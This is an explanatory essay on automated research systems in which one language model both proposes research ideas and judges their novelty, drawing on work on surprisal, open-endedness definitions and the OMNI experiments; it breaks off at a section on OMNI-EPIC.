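# When the Same Language Model Proposes Research Ideas and Judges Their Novelty

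## How one model comes to propose research ideas and judge them

Automated research systems are programs that do parts of scientific work, such as suggesting questions, planning experiments, running them and writing up the results. Many of them rely on large language models, the kind of program behind chat assistants. Such a system can generate thousands of research ideas, far more than anyone could pursue, so developers need a way to sort them. Some have people do it, while others use a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the ideas.

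The *proposer* is the model, or the call to a model (one request and its reply), that writes a research idea. The *judge* is the model or call that assesses how novel or interesting the idea is. In a *same-model loop*, one model fills both roles and its judgments guide what it proposes next. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that novelty depends on an observer. In a same-model loop, the observer is the model that proposed the idea.

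### Probabilities, sampling and surprisal

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the longer text. If it draws "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77. Repeating this process, called *sampling*, produces a paragraph or a research proposal. Because each draw is random, the same request can produce a different idea on every run, though more probable wordings turn up more often.

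The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the program until it predicts the words in a very large body of text well. Predicting well requires knowing facts as well as grammar. To complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", for example, a model needs the name Virginia Woolf, and it learns a great many such facts during training.

*Surprisal* is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to something. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits. An event with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, an event with probability one half has 1 bit, and every further halving adds another bit. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its words, so long texts score higher because of their length. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word, which removes that effect.

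*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a later chapter of the same textbook, uses a toy language with three words, red, green and blue, and the text "red red red red blue". Model A gives each word a probability of one third. Model B gives red 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each.

| | Surprisal of each "red" | Surprisal of "blue" | Average per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
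| Model A | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 3 |
| Model B | 0.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.92 bits | 1.89 |

Both rows use the same text. Model B predicts it better overall, but its surprisal for the final "blue" is twice model A's. Surprisal therefore depends on both the text and the model. The term refers to a number and doesn't imply that a program feels anything.

The surprisal of a sentence is also different from the surprisal of the idea in it. One idea can be worded in many ways, each of them improbable. A jumble of words can be very improbable without containing any idea. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model gives "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" a far higher probability than the same words in scrambled order.

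*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how improbable a research idea is for a model, rather than how improbable its wording is. The model under test writes multiple-choice questions about an idea it has not been shown and gives a probability for each answer. A second model, which is given the idea, picks the answers, and each answer adds its surprisal, in bits, to a total. The paper's illustration uses residual networks, a neural network design. The model gives "computer vision" a probability of 0.30 as the idea's field, so that answer adds 1.74 bits, and the three answers needed to reach the design total 7.38 bits. Wen and colleagues prove that if a model reaches an idea with *K* bits of guidance, it would produce the idea without help with a probability of at least 2 to the power of minus *K*, provided that the final check always accepts the idea. In the illustration, that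 lower bound is about 1 in 167.

### Judging by prompt

A prompt is the text a user gives a model to get a response. The model continues the prompt with probable words. Because developers train it on many questions followed by answers, a probable continuation of a question is usually an answer. Judging works the same way. The developer writes a prompt with instructions, criteria and the item to assess, then reads the verdict in the model's continuation.

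*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an LLM judge as a function that evaluates one or more samples given a context, which may include instructions, criteria, worked examples and earlier exchanges. The same idea can therefore get a different verdict if the context changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: a score for a single response, such as 1 to 10; a choice between two responses; and a rating against a reference answer, which helps most where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. A new research idea has no reference answer, so a novelty judge needs a substitute. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), the model receives a scoring rubric, the idea and a set of related works, and returns a score with a brief justification.

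A score of this sort differs from a surprisal, although both are sometimes loosely taken as what the model "finds" new. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the difference with the fragment "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can feed in the fragment and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly, or quote it in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported perfectly on its own predictions would give identical probabilities both ways, but nothing guarantees that it will. The prompt also tests the model's ability to report its predictions.

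Researchers disagree about how much the two methods share. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) conclude that prompted answers reflect real knowledge, but not the same knowledge that sets the probabilities, and they see no evidence that a model has privileged access to the knowledge behind its probabilities. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) is less inclined to rank one method above the other and loosely compares them to producing and understanding speech. Both papers are about language rather than the novelty of ideas, so they cannot settle how far a novelty score departs from surprisal. Even so, when a judge writes "novelty: 8", the 8 is a probable continuation of the prompt, and no step in the process looks up how improbable the idea was.

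Developers often cannot choose between the methods. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models, and Wen and colleagues note that many closed frontier models still do not offer it. A loop built on such a model has to rely on verdicts the model gives in words.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a research project aims to find out why newly planted street trees die in their first few summers. The program keeps an *archive*, a list of earlier ideas that it compares with each new one. The archive has two ideas so far: watering by soil sensor, and comparing bark mulch with gravel. The developer has set the pass mark at 7 out of 10.

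The program first sends the model the topic, the archive and a request for one new research idea. The model, as proposer, suggests watering the trees at night instead of at midday. In a separate call, the program then sends the same model a different prompt, which contains the archive and the candidate idea. This prompt asks the model to rate how novel and interesting the idea is, from 1 to 10, and give a reason. The reply describes night watering as a small variation on the sensor idea and scores it 3, so the program discards it.

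On the next attempt, the proposer suggests adding soil from around the roots of old trees on the same street to the planting holes, so that the young trees acquire the fungi that live there. The judge finds nothing about soil life in the archive and gives the idea an 8. The program stores the idea and prompts the proposer again. The prompt now contains three entries, one of them about fungi. Because a model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, ideas about fungi become more likely. The next proposal might be to test whether road salt kills the fungi.

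In this simple form, the model itself never changes, but the archive does, and the archive shapes the text from which every later idea starts. A mistaken verdict therefore influences later proposals, which it would not do if the verdicts only filtered ideas after all of them had been proposed.

Suppose a forestry institute published a trial of exactly this soil treatment years ago. The trial is *prior art*, published work that already contains the idea, but it appears nowhere in the archive. Unless the model learned about the trial in training and uses that knowledge in its reply, the judge will still write 8, and the archive will then contain a *false novelty*, a verdict of "new" on an idea that someone has already had.

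Real systems arrange these steps differently and sometimes merge them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for training simulated agents. One version uses a single prompt to request tasks from GPT-4 that are both learnable and interesting, so the model proposes and selects tasks in the same reply.

### Why developers give one model both jobs

The most obvious reason to use a model as the judge is that human review is slow and expensive. An expert who spent ten minutes on each idea would need about a month of working days to review a thousand, and a loop has to wait for each verdict before it can continue. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* notes that human assessment is costly or impractical for many tasks. *SurveyEval* (2025) attributes the wide use of model judges to scale, consistency and the low cost of annotation. Consistency is a limited advantage, though, because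 a judge can make the same mistake every time.

Researchers have no agreed formula for *interestingness*, the quality of being worth pursuing as well as new, though a formula would be even cheaper to use. Zhang and colleagues review many attempts at one and find that programs tend to satisfy the formula without achieving its purpose. For instance, a program built to maximise a novelty score may produce endless trivial solutions that differ only on the surface.

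Judging ideas was difficult for computers before language models existed. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) observed that a computer can combine familiar concepts in new ways indefinitely. The hard part is pruning the combinations until most of them are interesting, and Boden argued that programs lacked the rich knowledge people use to do this. Boden also explains in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that fixed criteria are a problem because whether a scientific finding is interesting depends on other current theories and on social questions, such as a possible medical use, and both change.

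Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained on human writing have learned what people find interesting or boring, because people write about it all the time. Hughes and colleagues likewise expect this training to equip a model both to vary existing material and to assess the results.

That is a fair argument for using a model as judge, but a much weaker one for using the same model that proposed the ideas. Most of the remaining reason is convenience, since there is only one service to pay for and a team with access to a very capable model will want it in both roles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats this as routine, saying that a judge may evaluate other models or the same one. Wen and colleagues instead chose a model distinct from all the proposers to check whether a proposed idea matched its target, so that no model would evaluate its own output.

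### New to the model and new to the world

Boden also draws the distinction that matters most when judging whether an idea is new. An idea is *psychologically* creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier. It is *historically* creative if, in addition, no one else has had it before, as far as anyone knows. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is imaginative and psychologically creative, but it is not historically creative because Shakespeare made the comparison first.

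Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been talking around the subject and had slipped one or more of the key ideas into the conversation. In a same-model loop, the prompt and the archive can supply key ideas in the same way. The proposal about road salt, for example, draws heavily on the entry on fungi just above it.

"New to the one who has it" is hard to define for a language model. A model trained on a large share of published writing has very probably processed *Macbeth*, but an obscure forestry report may or may not have been in the training text, and a user usually cannot find out. Even if the report was there, the model may not recall it when judging an idea. A same-model loop compares an idea with its archive and with whatever knowledge the model can draw on, so at best it can show that the idea is new to the model. Research needs ideas that are new to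 the world, and the loop can show that only if the judge's knowledge covers the relevant prior art.

### Independence and recognition

Two questions follow, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

The verdict may not be independent of the proposal. If the model proposed the soil treatment because its training text made fungi look promising, the same text may also lead the judge to score the treatment highly. In that case, the score of 8 adds no evidence. A separate call can still be useful, since it has a different prompt and can catch an obvious repetition such as the night watering. How much the judge shares the proposer's biases has to be measured.

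A judge that lacks knowledge of earlier work rates old ideas as new, as with the forestry trial. It may make the opposite error if it lacks the concepts needed to understand a new idea, and dismiss the idea as confused or mistake it for a familiar one. Boden recalls the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which is impossible under the assumption that all organic molecules are basically strings of carbon atoms. A judge that held to that assumption would have marked the proposal down.

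Fixing one problem can leave the other in place. A judge from a different company may have no bias toward the proposer's wording or habits, but if its developers trained it on much the same text, the forestry trial may be missing from both models. A literature search could find the trial for the original model, but that model might still score its own idea too generously.

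## Definitions of novelty that depend on who is looking

The soil treatment in the street-tree example was old to the forestry institute but new to the model that proposed it. Several researchers deal with such disagreements by defining novelty relative to an observer's knowledge at a given time. The observer needs a way to predict what comes next, or at least to tell a new item from an old one, but it doesn't have to be conscious.

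### Interest as progress

An early account of this kind came from work on artificial curiosity, which tries to make programs explore even without outside reward. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps trying to compress the record into fewer bits. Any regularity in the observations helps, because the agent hardly needs to store what it can predict. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes only a few symbols to write but makes a great many observations of falling apples predictable.

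Schmidhuber calls data more beautiful to an observer when that observer needs fewer bits to encode it. Interestingness is the rate at which the number of bits falls as the observer learns. In a working program, the reward is the number of bits the old compressor needs for the record so far, minus the number the improved compressor needs for the same record. Suppose an agent needs 9,000 bits to encode a list of which street trees died. It then discovers that trees beside salted roads die more often, and the list shrinks to 6,000 bits, so the reward is 3,000. If further study saves only another 50 bits, the reward is 50, and the list has become dull even though the agent now encodes it in fewer bits than before. Both compressors have to work on the same list, because otherwise a drop in bits could come from easier data rather than from learning.

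This measure separates interest from surprise. An agent in a dark room soon predicts everything it will see, while an agent in front of a screen of white noise predicts almost nothing, so the surprisal of each picture stays high. Schmidhuber counts both situations as boring because neither allows further progress. His first curious programs, in 1990, earned reward for prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor improves wherever it errs. Such a program can get stuck on noise, where it keeps making errors, so the next version rewarded improvement in prediction instead. A version from 1995 measured how much an observation changed the program's beliefs, a quantity that Baldi and Itti later named *Bayesian surprise*.

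Whether something is novel depends as much on what the observer can learn as on what it already knows. The digits of pi look random to a program that only gathers statistics on recent digits, because it will never predict the next digit better than chance. A program that searches for short algorithms could find one that generates all the digits, which would be a discovery for that program.

Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, judge that the theory has met with little approval. Its claims about art, jokes and beauty are sweeping, but its distinction between surprise and progress doesn't depend on them and reappears in later definitions.

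Schmidhuber's agent resembles a same-model loop in that one program chooses what to do and also computes how interesting the outcome was. However, at every step the agent receives input from an environment that its actions may influence but don't dictate. It can choose which tree to inspect, for example, but not whether the tree is dead. In the simple street-tree loop, the only new input after the start is more text from the model. A 1997 design went further and split the agent into two opposing modules, which proposed experiments in the form of programs and bet on the results. The system then ran the program, and the module that had predicted wrongly gave up its stake to the other. Each module therefore measured novelty against what its opponent already knew, and neither could win by declaring its own idea a surprise.

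### A process that never runs out

Compression progress measures what an observer learns from some data at some moment, but not whether the source of the data will stay interesting. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) addresses that question. It considers a process that generates tokens, which can be anything from observations to goals. An observer considers the process *open-ended* if, at every point in time, the process will later generate a token that is new from that observer's perspective. The observer may be a person whose standards nobody can inspect, or an algorithm with an explicit measure of novelty.

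The number of distinct tokens therefore has no limit, because after any moment at least one more new token must appear, and the same holds after that token. A process with a finite stock of tokens, however large, isn't open-ended.

Sigaud and colleagues show that the condition is easy to meet in uninteresting ways. A program that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3 never repeats a goal. Neither does an agent that keeps aiming for slightly higher speeds, even if it never exceeds its top speed. A naive observer has to accept both as open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues suggest a more demanding observer, who accepts only tokens that are "substantially new" or "interestingly new". This observer would reject the counting program, but the definition doesn't specify what the observer would check, so whoever supplies the observer must also supply most of the criteria.

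Confirming by observation that an agent is open-ended would take infinite time, so Sigaud and colleagues propose tracking how fast it discovers new goals and extrapolating. They count the agent as open-ended if the total keeps growing, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off. Someone still has to judge which goals are new. If a language model judges its own ideas, steady growth may mean only that the model kept calling them new.

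### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues replace "new from the observer's perspective" with something an observer could calculate. In their definition, a *system* produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as designs, game strategies or papers. An *observer* views the artifacts in order and uses those it has seen to predict later ones. A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. Let ℓ(t, T) be the loss when the observer has seen the first t artifacts and predicts artifact T, and let E be the average over any chance variation in the artifacts.

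The system is *novel* to the observer under this condition:

For every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

No matter when the observer stops learning, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that the observer would predict even worse.

The system is *learnable* under this one:

For every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

That is, the observer predicts any given artifact better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer. The invented losses below meet both conditions.

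| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Novelty means that the losses rise along each row, where the observer has stopped learning. Learnability means that they fall down each column, as the observer sees more. A score such as "8 out of 10 for novelty" doesn't correspond to anything in this table, because the definition concerns a whole sequence and an observer that keeps learning, whereas the judge in a loop rates one idea at a time.

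Learnability is stricter than novelty because it requires every additional artifact to help the observer predict later ones, while novelty allows an artifact to be easier to predict than the one before, as long as a harder one comes eventually. Hughes and colleagues concede that their learnability condition is rather strict and offer a weaker version, in which more history may fail to help, but only with a small probability. They also restate the definition in terms of compression, with the length of an artifact's code in place of the loss, and conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. The compression version comes close to Schmidhuber's theory, except that Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for finding a shorter description of what it has already seen, while the observer here has to do better on artifacts still to come.

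Hughes and colleagues don't treat interestingness as a separate condition. The observer's choice of loss defines it, so the interesting features of an artifact are those the observer tries to predict. If the loss ignores colour, a new colour can't make an artifact novel. In an appendix, they equate interestingness with learnability instead. The two descriptions are compatible, because the loss determines which features count and learnability determines whether the observer makes progress on them. Neither determines which features should count, which is a large part of the difficulty with research ideas. An observer whose loss covers wording may find an old idea novel when it is reworded, but an observer whose loss covers only the underlying mechanism will not. A loss also requires the observer to be able to describe the features it covers, so it is a poor guide to novelty that changes the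 observer's concepts.

### A television, a student and an oracle

A television that shows random noise is a standard test case in research on curiosity. Hughes and colleagues point out that an observer can learn the statistical distribution of the noise. Its prediction loss then remains high, but no future picture has a higher average loss than any other, so the noise does not meet their condition for novelty. They present this as an advantage over the definition of Sigaud and colleagues, because an observer that only compared pictures would keep finding new ones.

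Now suppose someone switches the television to a random channel at intervals, and each channel has its own arbitrary distribution. Every switch can bring something unexpected. But earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't improve predictions, and the sequence isn't learnable. A model that jumped at random between unrelated research topics would produce ideas that are unpredictable in much the same way.

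The positive example in Hughes and colleagues is a research student who reads a laboratory's papers in order. To a student who knows Newtonian mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict, quantum mechanics is more surprising still, and present-day particle physics is far out of reach. The laboratory's work is novel if its papers keep surprising the student, and learnable if the earlier papers help the student predict the current one. The student will probably ignore a paper's font and study its method closely, a preference that the choice of loss captures. Hughes and colleagues also specify that the student belongs to a different laboratory, and so didn't write the papers. They don't discuss this detail, but it matters for a loop in which the same model proposes ideas and judges their novelty.

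In Hughes and colleagues' third case, the artifacts are the successive strategies of a Go program that learns by playing against itself. They consider AlphaGo open-ended for expert human players. It finds winning moves that professionals would rarely choose, the experts improve by studying them, and the program then produces strategies that beat even the experts who have studied. Nothing the program does would be novel to an imagined oracle who already knows the perfect strategy and predicts how often each version of the program would win against it. For an average player, the program becomes novel early in its training, but its style later becomes so unusual that the player can no longer learn from it. The expert, the oracle and the average player can therefore classify the same program differently without any of them being wrong.

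Limited memory may also keep a longer history from helping an observer. A person who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will at some point forget what a derivative is, and will then find the article on the chain rule harder to follow, however much calculus they have read.

Hughes and colleagues also note that other researchers found strategies that beat strong reimplementations of one of these Go programs, and that some are simple enough for amateurs to learn. An open-ended system can therefore leave easy parts of its subject unexplored. Even if a judge rates a long run of ideas as new, the loop may not have tried the obvious alternatives.

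### Why the observer must fix the loss first

The definition would be meaningless if the observer could choose any loss. Hughes and colleagues therefore require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system, and to treat artifacts and predictions equally. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's artifacts, construct others that it finds novel and learnable, and credit the system with them. In the earlier example, the student could ignore the laboratory's papers, invent a separate line of research, and credit the laboratory with the progress.

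The rule gives less protection when one model both proposes and judges. A developer can still follow it to the letter by writing down a numerical loss before the first idea appears. But many loops use a prompted judge instead, and much of that judge's standard lies in the model itself, which is also the system under observation. It is hard to see how that standard could be independent of knowledge of the system. More fundamentally, the rule exists to stop an observer from substituting its own artifacts for the system's, and in a same-model loop the observer has produced the system's artifacts itself.

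### A system that observes itself

Hughes and colleagues ask, "Can an open-ended system be its own observer?" They answer that nothing in the definition rules it out in principle. A self-improving agent could produce a series of artifacts, each surprising given the earlier ones but more predictable the more of the series one knows. If the feedback from this self-observation also improves the system, they call the observer a *proxy observer*, because it is no longer outside the system. The judge in a same-model loop fits that description whenever its verdicts improve what the model proposes next.

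Hughes and colleagues describe the proxy observer as a component that steers the system towards content that is novel and learnable for "the true external observer", so the proxy's value depends on how well its judgments match that observer's. They also state that the observer in their definition cannot intervene on the system, whereas a judge that decides what enters the archive intervenes constantly. They don't discuss how the proxy's steering role fits with this restriction. The most natural reading is that a loop may use a proxy to search for ideas, but an observer outside the loop still determines whether the ideas are new. On that reading, a developer who reports the proxy's verdicts as the result has left out the external observer's judgment.

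Hughes and colleagues give two examples of self-observation, and both contain something that a same-model loop may lack. The first is AlphaGo's self-play. The program plays against its own strategy, searches possible moves to find replies that the strategy missed, and learns from them. It observes only itself, but the rules of Go determine who wins, so a bad move will still lose even if the program rates it highly.

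The second example is the human flash of insight, in which a person suddenly sees a problem in a new way that yields a solution. Hughes and colleagues count a series of such moments, each building on the last, as a self-observing open-ended system, since the discoveries are new to the person and help to predict the next one. The person can test each insight by checking whether it solves the problem, which is necessary because an insight can feel right and still be wrong.

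A research idea has no such test when the judge scores it, because nobody has carried it out yet. Hughes and colleagues themselves argue that an open-ended system has to create, refute and refine its knowledge by interacting with a source of evidence. They think a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model) could in principle recombine concepts endlessly if it drew on some external measure of validity. They are less hopeful without such a measure, because a model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended to any observer who can model that dataset, and the model itself is an obvious candidate for that observer. Their two examples are good evidence for self-observation when results come from outside the observer's opinion, but they lend little support to a loop in which the only result is another verdict in words.

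### Whether novelty becomes subjective

If open-endedness is defined from an observer's perspective, a system can be open-ended to an expert but not to an oracle. Such a definition seems to rule out objective claims about any particular system. Hughes and colleagues discuss this worry, citing Stanley and Soros (2016) and Stepney and Hickinbotham (2023). According to Soros and colleagues, the meanings of novelty, value and surprise all depend on who is evaluating, what they are evaluating and the context. Neither computational creativity research nor open-endedness research has an agreed standard measure. Soros and colleagues cite one definition of computational creativity that refers to behaviour "unbiased observers would deem to be creative", which makes creativity depend on observers but counts only unbiased ones.

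Hughes and colleagues first reply that the definition becomes objective once someone fixes the observer. The observer's losses then either satisfy the two conditions or they don't, and researchers can prove theorems and run experiments. To find out whether a system is open-ended for people, they would measure how well people predict it. Similarly, whether a street is too dark to read in depends on the reader, but it is a matter of fact for any given reader.

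This reply answers the general charge, but an experiment can establish open-endedness only over a finite period, because nobody can observe an infinite sequence. Hughes and colleagues therefore define a finite version of open-endedness and apply it to AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. They call AdA open-ended for a human observer over about a month of training, after which the novelty starts to level off.

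When the same model is both observer and system, it is less clear how to hold the observer fixed. An experimenter would have to specify the prompt, the archive, and the date from which novelty counts. Artificial life researchers disagree about such dates. Soros and colleagues report that Banzhaf and colleagues measured the most radical kind of novelty against the current description of an evolving system, so that a major transition could count only once, and that Taylor proposed measuring it against the system's initial description.

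Settling all of this would establish objectively how the model's ideas relate to its own expectations, but it would not tell a research team what they want to know. In Boden's terms, the first reply can make a claim of psychological novelty objective, but not a claim of historical novelty.

A result for one observer does not carry over to another. Hughes and colleagues list several practical ways to assess a system, including human feedback, a language model as judge, and a statistical learner that updates with each artifact. A developer who wants human feedback but can afford only a language model judge needs evidence that the two agree.

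In a second, more ambitious reply, Hughes and colleagues call it an open question whether all "reasonable" observers would judge the same systems to be open-ended, and they suggest a standard of reasonableness under which observers would agree. The standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. As Schmidhuber describes it, the method predicts with a weighted mixture of roughly all the probability distributions that a computer program could generate, and updates on each observation by Bayes' rule. It assumes only that the true distribution is in this class. Observers whose predictions come to approximate this ideal would eventually agree about what is predictable, and so about which systems are open-ended.

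Schmidhuber notes that no computer can carry out the method, because the mixture contains infinitely many distributions, so real observers can only approximate it. The word "eventually" also sets no time limit, which makes it little help for a loop that runs for a weekend. A particular language model may not be a reasonable observer in this sense, and its agreement with its own judgments can't establish that it is.

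Agreement might also leave less novelty to find. As Go experts approached perfect play, they would come to agree with the oracle, who finds nothing new in the program.

The remaining difficulty is that ideal observers could agree on whether the street-tree loop was open-ended without learning anything about trees. They converge because they learn from the same data, and in a same-model loop without outside input, those data are the model's own ideas. An observer who watched the loop for long enough would learn to predict which ideas the model tends to propose and which scores it tends to give them.

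## Systems that let a language model decide what is interesting

Few working systems are as closed as the street-tree loop. Most use something the model didn't write, such as a game score or a list of published papers. OMNI, OMNI-EPIC, the AI Scientist and Automated Capability Discovery differ in what outside information they use and at which step. The computer scientist Jeff Clune co-wrote the papers on all four, and the later papers cite OMNI. Because the four systems belong to one line of research, their similar designs are weak evidence that the design is right.

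Only the AI Scientist proposes research ideas in the usual sense. The others propose or select tasks for a game character, a simulated robot or a language model. The judge still makes much the same decision, which is whether an idea or task is worth pursuing given what is already in the archive. The results of each decision are also easier to count for tasks than for research ideas.

### The case that models carry human notions of interest

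OMNI ("Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness") starts from a weakness in measures of progress like Schmidhuber's. An agent that picks tasks by how fast it is improving will avoid tasks that are impossible or already mastered, but it still faces an endless supply of trivial tasks it can learn. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. It can improve at each arrangement, so rewarding improvement gives it no reason to stop.

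A formula that excluded trivia would be subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on the sense of interest that they expect models to pick up from human writing. They compare the human sense of interest to US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart's remark, "I know it when I see it". They call a foundation model prompted to identify which tasks or ideas people would find interesting a *model of interestingness*.

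The argument is most convincing for choices people have often written about, such as which skill a beginner should practise next. Much less has been written about what is worth trying at the edge of a research field, so a model has less to learn from there.

Goodhart's law also applies to the model of interestingness. Zhang and colleagues expect any such model to show flaws once a system optimises against it, for instance if developers trained a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting. They propose to keep correcting the model with new human ratings. OMNI doesn't train a generator in this way, so its experiments don't show how soon the model would fail. A loop that generates thousands of ideas and keeps those a model rates highly applies a milder form of the same pressure.

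### How OMNI chooses a task

In OMNI's main experiments, the researchers, not the language model, supply a fixed list of tasks. An agent learns them by trial and reward, and OMNI sets how often the agent practises each one.

The program first measures learning progress. For each task, it keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate, *p*: one that follows recent results and one that lags behind. It passes both through the function

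f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

and takes the absolute difference. If the recent average is 0.2 and the lagging one 0.1, the difference is 0.19. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, it is only 0.015. The same gain therefore counts about 13 times as much on a task that the agent rarely completes. Because the difference is absolute, a falling success rate also counts, which sends the agent back to tasks it is forgetting.

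The program and the language model then label each task interesting or boring. The program starts with the task that has the highest success rate and labels it interesting by default. It tells the model that the agent does this task well and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison. It then repeats these steps with the tasks the model didn't rule out, until every task has a label. The model only rules tasks out, and the agent's success rates in the game determine which remaining task comes next.

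Finally, the program multiplies the sampling weight of every task labelled boring by 0.001. If "place table", "collect stone" and "collect 2 wood" show equal learning progress and the model labels only the last one boring, the agent will practise "collect 2 wood" about once in 2,000 draws. If the model labels a task boring by mistake, the agent will therefore almost never practise it until the program sorts the tasks again.

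### Results in a simplified Minecraft

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They labeled 15 of its 22 tasks, those unrelated to survival, as interesting. They added 90 "boring" tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks, which they assumed the agent always fails. An agent that picks tasks at random from this list gets an extremely challenging one about nine times in ten.

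GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting. Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with uniform sampling and with learning progress alone, running each method ten times for 100 million steps per run. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives the median results.

| Method | Interesting or boring tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success rate on interesting tasks |
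|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 0.52 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 0.78 |

OMNI's advantage is large and statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence about human notions of interest, because the researchers themselves decided which tasks were interesting and the study includes no ratings from players or other outsiders. Zhang and colleagues also wrote an "oracle", a rule that gives full weight to the 15 tasks they considered interesting and a weight of 0.001 to all the others. GPT-3's choices worked nearly as well as the oracle's, which shows that they largely matched the researchers' own.

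The prompt made that agreement easier to reach. It contained three worked examples. In the first, the agent can already collect wood, and the sample answers mark "collect wood", "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting. The prompt therefore gave GPT-3 the rule for identifying boring tasks before it judged any, so it could have scored well without having learned a sense of what is interesting from its training.

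Part of the result doesn't depend on the labels. The OMNI agents appear to have learned about 68 of the tasks that the researchers called boring (the second column minus the third), compared with 46 for agents trained using learning progress alone. Concentrating on varied skills helped with the repetitive tasks too, presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood needs little practice to collect two.

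Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler judge on this test. They replaced GPT-3's verdicts with a comparison of *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A task counted as boring if its description fell into the same cluster as one already on the interesting list. In runs of 30 million steps, this method's results did not differ significantly from OMNI's.

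OMNI began to do significantly better than the embedding method when the researchers added compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The embedding method tends to overrate compounds because their descriptions are longer and look different, even if the agent already knows both parts. OMNI's agents learned 96 interesting or boring tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. The three worked examples contain no compounds, so this result is the better evidence that a language model contributes a judgment that a simple distance measure lacks.

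### A judge that knew more than the learner

In another test, the task list included synonyms, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". GPT-3 classified "gather wood" as boring once the agent could collect wood. That is correct for anyone who knows English, but this agent received each task as an unordered set of words and had no prior knowledge of language, so it still had to learn that the two instructions meant the same thing.

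Because of this mistake, OMNI's agents learned only 307 tasks, compared with 302 using learning progress alone and 389 with the oracle. Zhang and colleagues then added a statement to the prompt that the agent lacked this knowledge and perceived synonyms as completely different tasks. GPT-3's judgments changed, and the agents learned 393 tasks.

The judge had measured novelty against its own knowledge instead of the agent's. The researchers could find this error because they had an oracle and a count of learned tasks to compare the judge with, but research ideas usually have no such oracle.

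### Proposing and judging in one reply

The OMNI version in which GPT-4 proposes tasks uses a simulated kitchen. GPT-4 reads a description of the kitchen, along with the tasks the agent does well and those it cannot do yet. It then suggests three new tasks that should be learnable and interesting, such as "Slice the potato with the knife". It also writes each task as a sequence of conditions, such as the potato being sliced, and the simulator checks whether the agent has met them.

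In this experiment, a task counted as learned if the agents succeeded at it more than 60% of the time. OMNI's agents learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 for learning progress and none for uniform sampling. However, the other two methods drew their tasks from random combinations of conditions, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, and most of these were too hard. Each method was also scored only on the tasks it had sampled. The result shows that GPT-4 is much better than chance at proposing feasible kitchen tasks, but not whether choosing interesting tasks also helped.

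### OMNI-EPIC adds a second check

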